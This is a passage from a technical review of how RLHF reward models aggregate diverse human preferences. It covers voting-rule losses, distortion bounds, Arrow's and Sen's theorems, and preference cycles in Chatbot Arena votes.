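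These examples show that violations are possible but don't establish that they are common. Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as when a developer trains on judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation would then give a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful. The examples also rely on responses with nearly identical features. Reversing two such responses does little harm if they are almost equally good, but it could do serious harm if the features barely reflect a difference that people care about.

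### Choosing comparisons to restore unanimity

Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the right comparisons can restore unanimity for linear rewards. Each comparison has a direction and a length, given by the difference between the two responses' features. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two voters have different priorities, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those between responses that nobody compared.

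With such data, each voter's loss depends only on the length of the fitted arrow and its angle to the arrow representing that voter's priorities. If the fitted arrow violated a unanimous preference, turning it in the direction all the voters prefer would bring it closer to every voter's arrow and reduce the total loss, so the original arrow couldn't have been the best fit.

A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling the feature differences before calculating the loss. Without this step, unanimity can fail even when the directions are evenly spread. Covering all directions is harder because there may be thousands of features, and a model's responses may vary along only some of them. The developer might have to reweight the data or collect new comparisons.

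Even with ideal data, the reward doesn't follow every majority, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should. If the voters formed two groups with different priorities, a reward that followed the majority would switch completely from one group's priorities to the other's once the second group passed 50% of voters. A compromise between them may be better.

Making a reward model's features more detailed can increase its excess loss. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides this loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The other comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce, such as cycles, and it can grow because more detailed features reveal more of these preferences. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers,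 total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Hiding cycles doesn't necessarily make a reward better. An unrestricted scoring function doesn't have to use extra detail, so more detailed features can't make its best possible fit worse. If adding detail increases the total loss, the cause must be restrictions on the function or imperfect training. In the three-way cycle, for example, merging two of the responses moves loss from one part to the other but leaves the total unchanged.

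### Losses modelled on other voting rules

The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a choice that an annotator rejected. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design losses that level off instead. Their Soft Kemeny loss for one comparison is

σ(−(r(winner) − r(loser)) / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the loss changes around a tie. As τ approaches zero, the loss becomes 1 if the scores contradict the annotator and 0 if they agree. Minimising it then gives the ranking with the fewest contradicted votes, which is the Kemeny rule. In the colour example, blue over red over green contradicts 4 of the 15 votes, while the Borda order of red over blue over green contradicts 5. Soft Kemeny therefore favours blue.

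Their other loss, Soft Copeland, is meant to imitate the Copeland rule, but the proofs don't establish this. One theorem shows that the loss gets the majority's direction right for a single pair considered alone, which is also true of Bradley–Terry. Another uses a count of wins implied by the fitted scores rather than of contests decided by voters. With a perfectly sharp curve and negligible regularisation, Soft Copeland also just counts contradicted votes, so it becomes the Kemeny rule. In the 23-voter cycle, Copeland produces a three-way tie, while Kemeny ranks B first, then C, then A.

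An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences among five to nine options. They gave each option its own freely adjustable score and didn't train a language model. When the simulated choices mixed several hidden contexts, Soft Kemeny always ranked a Condorcet winner first if one existed, while Bradley–Terry often didn't.

The levelling off also has the drawback described earlier for KTO: training barely corrects a pair that the model ranks confidently but wrongly.

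A limited reward model can still undermine the intended rule. An and colleagues list Kemeny as respecting unanimity, but Ge and colleagues show that it can fail to when rewards must be linear. A sharp Soft Kemeny loss depends almost entirely on the order of the scores, so a developer who uses it needs another way to set the gaps between scores that policy training requires.

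## How much average welfare is lost when only comparisons are seen

When people always choose the response they prefer, win rates can hide the average utility gap. When choices are noisy, one person's repeated comparisons show which of their preferences are stronger, but the population's win rates still don't reveal the average gap.

Suppose everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. In one population, everyone is indifferent between A and B, so A wins half of the comparisons. In another, a tenth of the people gain 10 units from getting A instead of B, and the rest lose 0.22. That tenth nearly always picks A and the rest pick it 44.5% of the time, so A again wins about half of the comparisons. But in this second population, choosing A raises average utility by 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.22, or about 0.8 units per person. Collecting more comparisons would only give a more precise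 estimate of the same 50% win rate.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. Widening a person's utility gap from 0 to 0.22 raises their chance of picking the better response by more than 5 percentage points, while widening it from 5 to 10 raises it by less than 1. Halpern and colleagues note that if the curve were a straight line, the average win rate would rise in proportion to the average utility gap, so the gap could be recovered from the win rate. For any other curve, there are pairs of populations like the two above.

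*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends this to the trained policy, showing that neither RLHF nor DPO can reliably find the best policy for average utility from anonymous comparisons. If either could, a developer could use the formula behind DPO to recover the average utility gaps from that policy, but anonymous comparisons don't contain that information.

### How the standard fit discounts strong preferences

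Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example in which the fitted reward has the wrong sign. In one version, 70% of users prefer A to B by 1 unit and 30% prefer B to A by 10 units. A wins 51.2% of comparisons, so it gets the higher reward, even though choosing it over B lowers average utility by 2.3 units. A would still win more than 51% if the minority's preference were a thousand times stronger.

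They also derive a formula for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of individual people's weights. This average counts people more when their choices are more variable, so someone who often wavers has more influence than someone who is nearly always certain.

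A person's influence on the fit levels off as their preferences strengthen, whereas in a true average of utilities it would keep growing. The person's share shrinks, but their own weights grow, and the two changes roughly cancel. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that the fit ignores the most decided people in the limit.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case loss. In their model, each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and everyone makes Bradley–Terry choices with the same β. The developer has unlimited comparisons, and draws the two responses in each one independently from a fixed distribution. A method's distortion is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect,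 while a distortion of 3 means that, for some population, the method delivers only a third of the best achievable average utility.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is close to β/2 when β is large.

The proof builds a population in which every pair of responses is tied. For example, let β = 5 and suppose about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority picks the special response over any other 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so across the whole population it wins 50% of the time. The other responses tie with each other because everyone is indifferent between them.

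The data would look the same whichever response was special, so a method can only guess which one it is. With hundreds of responses, the guess will almost certainly be wrong. The policy then has an average utility of 0.08 when 0.20 was possible, a ratio of about 2.5. If the majority's preference is made milder, and the minority smaller to keep the ties, the ratio rises to the bound of 2.53.

The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably. A very reliable annotator picks the better response almost every time, whether it is slightly or far better, so their choices reveal less about the strength of their preferences.

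### Bounding the curve with straight lines

The logistic curve prevents exact recovery of average utility, but two straight lines bound the error. The steeper line is tangent to the curve where the utility gap is zero and has slope s = β/4. The shallower line joins the points on the curve at gaps of 0 and 1 and has slope c = σ(β) − 1/2.

If a person prefers x to y, the curve lies below the steeper line, so their chance of picking x exceeds one half by at most s times the gap. If they prefer y, their chance of picking x falls short of one half by at least c times the gap. Because utilities are never negative and s is larger than c, both cases imply

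P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ s · u(x) − c · u(y)

The right-hand side is linear, so the same inequality holds for averages over the population. Writing U for average utility,

win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ s · U(x) − c · U(y)

Suppose a method delivers x, and x wins at least half of its comparisons with the best response y. Then the left-hand side is at least zero, so U(y)/U(x) is at most s/c, which equals the lower bound above.

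Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which a later section explains, meets this condition. It looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy the drift limit allows, including the one with the highest average utility. NLHF therefore attains the best possible guarantee, regardless of the reference policy, the drift limit or the mix of responses compared. This assumes that training reaches the equilibrium.

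Without a drift penalty, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. That response wins at least half the time against a randomly drawn response, but it may lose to the best one. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to apply the inequality twice, so their upper bound on RLHF's distortion is the square of the optimal distortion. They also show that when β is large, RLHF's distortion can be close to β, which is about twice the optimum, or higher.

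Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lower the upper bound to twice the optimum, assuming each person ranks all the responses. The older bound is still tighter when β is below about 3.8, and the last column of this table gives the tighter of the two.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Guarantee for RLHF without a drift penalty |
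|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound of twice the optimum for the Copeland rule, which a developer approximates by training on majority labels. Rules that use only first choices do much worse. If a policy gives each response as often as people rank it first, its distortion can grow in proportion to the number of responses. Such a policy can deliver very little utility on average, even though it may seem fair to each group.

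### When a drift limit makes RLHF much worse

Gölz and colleagues also study training with a hard limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which they prove is equivalent to the usual penalty. Their construction shows how such a limit can hurt RLHF. In this version of it, β = 10 and there are three responses:

| Response | Value to 1 person in 1,000 | Value to everyone else | Average utility |
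|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |

A and B both lose almost every comparison with C, but B's few supporters let it win 0.105% of them, while A wins 0.062%. When people compare A and B directly, they pick A 73% of the time. But if C appears in the data 2,000 times as often as A or B, these direct comparisons are so rare that the fitted reward ranks B above A.

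Without a drift limit this would do no harm, because the policy would answer C. But suppose the reference policy splits its answers evenly between A and B and gives C so rarely that the limit prevents the trained policy from switching to it. RLHF then shifts towards B and gives an average utility of about 0.001, a hundredth of what A would give. Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with β. If the developer chooses the two responses in each pair jointly instead of independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model and deliberately samples new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

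*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the reference policy gives. In the example, nearly all the comparisons involve C, which the reference policy almost never produces. The paper measures the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference policy. It proves that RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards, has distortion of order βB in a representative range of penalty strengths, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without a mismatch, distortion is of order β, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

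B is a logarithm, so a response that is a thousand times as common in the data as in the reference policy's output gives a B of only about 7. Oko and colleagues therefore describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The two papers don't contradict each other, since Gölz and colleagues had left open the case without mismatch. A developer who follows the standard procedure and draws both responses from the reference policy is close to that case, but one who reuses comparisons of other models' answers may be far from it. The constant factor can still matter, because a method with twice the optimal distortion could deliver half as much utility in the worst case.

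| Method | Further assumptions | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | One comparison per person | At least about β/2 for large β |
| NLHF | Training reaches the equilibrium | At most the same bound |
| RLHF, no drift limit | Each person ranks all responses | At most twice that bound |
| RLHF with a drift limit | Compared responses may differ from the reference policy's | Can grow exponentially with β |
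| RLHF with a drift limit and clipped rewards | Compared responses come from the reference policy | Of order β |

All these results assume that people have the same β and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Gölz and colleagues also treat each prompt separately, so their bounds don't cover errors in generalising from one prompt to another.

Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where the utility scale starts. In the example with β = 5, the policy loses 0.12 units per person. If every response gave everyone an extra 0.5 units, people would make the same choices and the loss would stay the same, but the ratio would fall from about 2.5 to 1.2. The bounds are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how much a real chatbot's users lose.

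### When one comparison per person is enough

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one comparison per person can reveal average utility if preferences have more structure. In its model, a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and each person's weights form a vector of length 1. People choose without error, and the developer can find pairs of responses that differ in any direction in feature space.

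For each comparison, the developer records the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one. If one person answered comparisons in every direction, the average of the recorded directions would point the same way as that person's own arrow, because the sideways parts would cancel. This average would also have the same length for everyone. The developer can therefore ask many people one random question each, average the recorded directions, and rescale the result to get the population's average arrow.

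For example, suppose 60% of people care only about accuracy and 40% only about brevity. With two features, the recorded directions average 0.64 × (0.6, 0.4). Dividing by 0.64 gives the correct weights for average utility, 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on brevity. A majority vote on each pair would always pick the more accurate option, regardless of brevity.

This is consistent with the lower bound because the equal-length assumption supplies the missing information. Under that assumption, someone who is almost indifferent about one pair must care more about other pairs, and comparisons in other directions reveal this. But the assumption also gives a person with mild preferences about everything the same weight as a person with intense ones. If low-income students cared far more than other customers about all the chatbot's answers, this method would not detect it.

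### Two comparisons, or a choice among three

Even in this structured model, one comparison per person can't distinguish a response that leaves everyone indifferent from one that half the people love and half hate. A second comparison helps because it shows which answers the same person tends to give. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of arrows. One question per person is also enough if it asks whether they strongly prefer a response, for almost any threshold of "strongly". Knowing the distribution lets a developer pursue goals other than average welfare, such as fairness between groups, which a later section covers.

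*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies noisy choices among three responses offered at once. Suppose one answer to a political question leans left, one is neutral and one leans right. In one population, everyone is indifferent. In the other, half the people value the answers at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half at −3, 0 and 3. With β = 1, choices between any two answers split evenly in both populations. But when people choose from all three, the indifferent population picks the neutral answer a third of the time and the divided one picks it less than 5% of the time.

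Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier result from econometrics to show that one such choice from each of many anonymous people is enough to identify the distribution of preferences. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the features vary enough between responses.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar advantage in a model where utilities are normally distributed across people and can be correlated between responses. With three or more responses, infinitely many versions of this model predict the same pairwise win rates. Best-of-three choices identify the right version, up to a shared shift and scale. Majorities already rank responses correctly by average utility in this model, because the normal distribution is symmetric. The third option reveals the relative sizes of the gaps in average utility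 and which responses appeal to the same people.

Some developers may already have such data. Halpern and colleagues note that when annotators rank several responses, developers often split the ranking into pairs. Fitting those pairs as independent comparisons discards the links between answers that these methods need.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the ordinary comparisons and change the loss function. Their sign estimator chooses the reward that contradicts the fewest recorded choices, regardless of how large the score gaps are. The Kemeny rule from the previous section minimises the same count.

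The method assumes that people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average. For every person whose gap between A's utility and B's is larger than average, there is another whose gap is smaller than average by the same amount. When the average gap is zero, these people's choices balance and A wins half the time. Raising everyone's gap by the same amount raises A's win rate above half. The majority therefore prefers the response with the higher average utility, and with unlimited data the sign estimator recovers that order. The standard fit can still get the order wrong under the same assumption.

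The researchers tested the method on "digital twins", language models set up to imitate real people, without assuming that the twins' preferences were symmetric. The angle between the fitted weights and the true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked against the population's average preference fell from 12% to 8%.

But symmetry rules out the cases that cause the largest losses. In the example where 70% of users slightly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B, the sign estimator also chooses A because the majority does, so it would still train the chatbot to leave out the Pell Grant. The method corrects errors in how the standard fit combines many pairs, but gives no extra weight to a minority with much more at stake.

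### Adding response times

Response times can help with such a minority, in theory. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* applies the drift-diffusion model to anonymous people who each make one choice. In the example that opened this section, β = 1 corresponds to a decision barrier of 0.5, so an indifferent person takes 0.25 time units on average to decide, while someone with a gap of 10 takes 0.05. The two populations have the same win rate, but only one has a tenth of its members deciding five times as fast as the rest.

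The paper derives a weight for each response time. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, multiplying each choice by its weight and averaging the results gives the average utility gap, regardless of the mix of people. The weights depend on the barrier, which the method estimates mainly from the fastest responses. In simulations and on a dataset of people's choices between sooner and later rewards, the method did as well as one that was given the barrier in advance. Estimates based on choices alone stayed biased no matter how much data they used.

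The method assumes that everyone has the same barrier, meaning that they are equally cautious. It also needs response times that reflect deliberation, and those that Kaufmann and colleagues tried on real judgments of text did not help.

### Guarantees for several groups at once

A policy can have a high average utility and still serve one group of users badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use the fact that a chatbot with user accounts can give different people different answers. Suppose half the users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other half value A at 0 and B at 1. Any policy that treats everyone the same has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that gives each group the response it prefers has an average utility of 1.

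A developer can run NLHF separately for each group if the groups don't overlap. But a user may be a nurse, a parent and a non-native speaker, and K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, each with little data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, GLHF, keeps a policy for each group and combines the ones that apply to a user. It then updates those policies from that user's single comparison.

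With enough data, every group gets the optimal distortion guarantee, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also rises as the smallest group's share of users shrinks. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the drift limit allows the policy to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1 for any β.

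The researchers tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF. A second test used six answers to one question, with ratings from a language model instead of people.

GLHF requires the developer to list the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. It could protect the low-income students only if the chatbot had information related to their income. When the available information is unrelated to people's preferences, Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm limited to one comparison per person can improve on the original bound.

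## What the impossibility theorems rule out

The distortion bounds measure how much welfare an aggregation rule can lose. Other results in social choice theory show that no rule can meet certain requirements together. The best known is Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, about rules that turn people's rankings into one collective ranking. It has five conditions:

- **Any rankings.** The rule gives a result for every combination of individual rankings.
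- **Consistency.** The collective ranking compares every pair of options, and if it puts A over B and B over C, it also puts A over C.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A over B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the collective ranking orders A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- **No dictator.** There is no single person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.

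Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options. Any four of them are compatible:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Consistency, because majorities can form a cycle |
| Borda count | Independence |
| Copy one annotator's ranking | No dictator |
| Use a fixed ranking and ignore everyone | Unanimity |
| Majority vote, but only for rankings that never produce a cycle | Any rankings |

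### Why the conditions clash

The proof shows that the first four conditions concentrate all the power in one person. Call a group decisive if the collective ranking puts one option over another whenever everyone in the group does. Unanimity makes the whole population decisive. Now take any decisive group with at least two members, divide it into two parts, and give people the three rankings from the earlier Condorcet cycle:

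| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | A, B, C |
| Second part of the group | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

Both parts prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B over C. If it also puts A over C, the first part has prevailed, although everyone else prefers C to A. If it doesn't, consistency requires it to put B over A, and the second part has prevailed, although everyone else prefers A to B. In both cases, a smaller group has overruled everyone else on one pair.

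Independence extends this power to other rankings. Suppose the smaller group prevails for A over C, its members rank A over C over some fourth option D, and everyone else ranks C over both A and D. The collective ranking then puts A over C, and by unanimity C over D, so it puts A over D however the others order those two. By independence, it also puts A over D in every other profile where all the group's members do. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the smaller group is decisive. Dividing it repeatedly leaves one decisive person, a dictator.

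### How green affects red and blue

As an earlier section showed, red wins the Borda count in the five-person example, but without green, blue beats red by 3 to 2.

Arrow's condition also applies when the options stay the same and only the rankings change. Suppose the two people who rank red over green over blue move green to last place. All five people still order red and blue as before, but blue now wins the Borda count 8 to 7.

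Red's lead over blue depends on how many options people place between them. Each person who prefers red adds one point to the lead, plus one for each option in between, and each person who prefers blue subtracts points in the same way. In the original rankings, red's lead is 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1. After green moves, it is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1.

The Borda count meets a weaker form of independence, which Stanford's textbook chapter sets out. If every person keeps two options in the same order, with the same number of options between them, the winner can't switch from one to the other. This condition lets the rule use the number of options between the two as a rough sign of how strongly someone prefers one to the other.

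Conitzer and colleagues see weakening independence as the general lesson of research after Arrow. A fitted reward always gives a consistent ranking, so RLHF already involves a choice of this kind. When it ranks responses by Borda count, it violates independence.

### Sen's theorem

Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem on individual rights shows that no rule can work for all rankings, respect unanimity, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

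In his example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book than leave it to Lewd, and Lewd would enjoy seeing Prude read it. If Prude has a right not to read and Lewd has a right to read, then nobody reading it must beat Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it must beat nobody reading it. That leaves only Lewd reading it, but unanimity rules this out because both prefer that Prude read it.

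Weakening independence doesn't avoid Sen's theorem, because the theorem doesn't assume independence. It requires only that at least one option is unbeaten, not that the options form a consistent ranking.

### From the theorems to universal alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies both theorems to RLHF. He concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating all annotators equally. Two developers whose annotators have the same preferences could therefore produce different models, so he wants developers to publish their voting rules.

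He concludes from Sen's theorem that a democratic procedure can't protect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator, and he argues that any system trained with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". He recommends building systems for particular groups or tasks.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out treating annotators equally. The Borda count, the Copeland rule and ranked pairs all do so, though each fails another of Arrow's conditions. Developers can therefore choose among several fair rules. These can pick different winners, which is a good reason for developers to publish the rule they use.

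Sen's theorem implies that rights and unanimity clash for some combinations of preferences, but not that they clash in every population. If all users want the same answer, for example, they can all have it. The conclusion about every user therefore doesn't follow from the theorem.

Mishra's own example shows how particular the combination has to be. Two annotators consider three statements about a political party:

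| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It's complicated | The party is fascist | The party is not fascist |
| B | The party is not fascist | It's complicated | The party is fascist |

Mishra argues that individual rights favour "it's complicated" over "fascist", and "not fascist" over "it's complicated", and that this conflicts with unanimity. But "not fascist" meets every requirement, because B's right favours it over "it's complicated" and there is no statement that both annotators prefer to it. To recreate Sen's conflict, B would have to rank "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "it's complicated" last, which would be strange for someone who wants to defend the party.

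If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer and people want different ones, some of them will be disappointed. This weaker claim follows from the disagreement itself and doesn't depend on either theorem.

### Comparing utilities between people

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If a developer knew everyone's utilities on a common scale, ranking responses by average utility would meet the other conditions. In the colour example, green has no effect on the totals given earlier, 2 + 3s for red and 3 for blue, where s is the value each blue voter places on red.

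In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up utilities. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But his theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them requires some way to compare one person's gains with another's.

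Arrow's conclusion still holds when each person's utilities are measured on a separate scale. Rescaling everyone's utilities to put them on a common scale, with each person's best available response worth 1 and their worst worth 0, makes the winner depend on whether green is available again. A blue voter gives red s points when green is present, but 0 if the developer removes green, because red is then that voter's worst option. Whenever s is above 1/3, removing green from the sample changes the winner from red to blue.

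Comparisons don't supply a common scale either, as the previous section showed, so this escape from Arrow's theorem needs other data or further assumptions.

### Preferences with structure

Arrow's theorem also requires the rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real preferences may be more orderly. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction. Preferences about answer length could be single-peaked. Suppose five people want answers of 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. In a majority vote, the 200-word answer beats any shorter one, because the three people who want at least 200 words prefer it, and any longer one, because the three who want at most 200 words prefer it.

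When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is always the Condorcet winner, and majority preferences never form a cycle. Majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. The three-way cycle can't arise because it requires each option to be somebody's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle option last.

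The five colour voters have single-peaked preferences, with red between green and blue, and the median voter's favourite is blue. The Borda count still picks red, so a standard reward model fitted to all the votes doesn't benefit from the single-peaked structure. To benefit from it, a developer would have to use a rule that follows majorities.

Most responses also differ in more than one way. If people care about length, tone and political slant at once, there may be no single line that fits everyone's rankings, and cycles become possible again.

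### Different responses for different people

Conitzer and colleagues question whether everyone needs the same response. They compare the problem to a group choosing a restaurant, where people who disagree strongly can eat in different places. Developers could likewise build separate AI systems for groups with different values. A single system could also vary its answers to a controversial question, or list a few answers that represent different views.

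Giving each user their favourite response removes Sen's conflict if people care only about the responses they receive themselves. It respects everyone's rights, and there is no alternative that everyone would prefer. The conflict remains when people care about what others receive, which Stanford's chapter calls having nosy preferences. For example, someone who wants nobody to see bomb-making instructions won't be satisfied with a chatbot that hides them only from that person.

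Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals could come into conflict. They add that some institutions, such as the US federal government, need one system for everyone.

### When a reward can follow every majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when a reward model can agree with every majority preference, which requires only that it give the higher score to the response a majority prefers in each pair. If there are no ties, such a reward model exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, one response beats all the others and can get the highest score. Repeating this step with the remaining responses gives each of them a score.

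Even then, standard training may not find this reward, as the colour voters show.

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. If three annotators each rank the responses in a random order, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56%. With 300 responses, that chance falls to 0.3%.

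The result covers more than purely random rankings, but it assumes that a fixed number of annotators all draw their rankings independently from the same Plackett–Luce model, with the responses' weights in a limited range. Under this strong assumption, annotators differ by chance and not because they belong to groups with different values.

Under that model, choices in the whole population follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so a reward model can represent them perfectly. The cycles come from asking only a few people. For example, if three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, three annotators produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, and 101 annotators almost never do. If all the weights are equal, the population is evenly split on every pair, and a small sample turns those ties into random majorities.

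The guarantee also weakens quickly as annotators are added. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the bound in the proof guarantees a 95% chance of a cycle once three annotators have ranked about 124,000 responses. With five annotators, it takes about 72 million. Cycles may become likely with far fewer responses, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. Dong and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that cycles become certain as the number of annotators grows, but it shows this for a growing number of responses.

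Real disagreement could make cycles more or less common. Three lasting groups with the rankings in the earlier table would produce a cycle no matter how many people the developer asked, while single-peaked preferences would prevent cycles.

One cycle among hundreds of responses may also do little harm. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. A reward that ranks the fourth response first would still lead to the majority's choice. A later section covers what to do when no response beats all the others.

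### Cycles in real comparisons

The closest measurement comes from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of chatbots, leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes. It split the log-odds of the results into a part that scores could reproduce and a cyclic part that they could not. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. In simulations where votes followed a Bradley–Terry model, sampling noise alone produced a cyclic part of 2.5% on average, and one above 4.2% in less than 1% of simulations.

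The 4.2% figure is not the share of comparisons that belonged to a Condorcet cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with 60% of the votes, there is no majority cycle. But given the first two results, Bradley–Terry predicts 69% for A over C, and the gap between 69% and 60% still adds to the cyclic part.

The best fit using a single score lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise. In a cycle where each majority is two thirds, the loss is 0.082 bits, about 60 times the noise-adjusted figure.

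The excess looked largest for coding prompts and absent for mathematics, though there was too little data on each subject to be sure. It was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level when ties counted as half a win for each side. The paper's theory is that people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, which can make their choices inconsistent with any set of scores. Combining votes across prompts and annotators can have the same effect.

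*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also used Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4 won a majority against every other chatbot in the paper's selection, which made it the Condorcet winner, but the results as a whole did not fit a single ordering.

Both analyses compare chatbots across many prompts, whereas a reward model compares responses to one prompt. Averaging over prompts could hide cycles as well as create them. No one seems to have published a count of cycles in people's comparisons of responses to the same prompt.

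Some studies of language models use artificially constructed preference cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) started from responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then changed the criterion from one comparison to the next. Response A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The four resulting datasets had 216 to 363 cases each. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built larger patterns in the same way, adding a fourth response that beat the other three. Such data can show whether a model is able to learn a cycle, but not how often people's preferences form one.

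### Detailed representations and consistent scores

A cycle in preferences affects a reward model only if its features distinguish the responses in the cycle. More detailed features can therefore increase the loss from preferences that no single score can reproduce, as Dong and colleagues found.

Adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A measures how much a cycle of preferences conflicts with giving each response a single score. If scores explain the choices, the sum is zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A two-thirds of the time each, the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Larger sums provably force a larger minimum loss, as long as the scores don't predict more lopsided results than the data show.

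Suppose the model treats A and C as the same response because its features can't distinguish them. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so the model predicts that both tie with B, and the cycle disappears. But the model must also predict a tie between A and C, although two thirds of people prefer C.

Training won't necessarily find the best level of detail. Dong and colleagues study repeated rounds in which a developer refits the features and the reward, then shifts the sampled responses towards those with high rewards. They prove that this process can settle only when every response still in the data has the same reward. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss rose. But their set-up has no fixed reference policy, so each round moves the responses further from where they started. The drift penalty in standard RLHF would limit this movement.

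In the three-way cycle, each third of the population has a consistent ranking. A reward model that takes the annotator's group as an input, rather than only details about the responses, could therefore give each group its own scores and represent everyone's preferences without conflict. The developer would still have to decide which group's scores to use when everyone must receive the same response.

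## Training towards the equilibrium of a preference game

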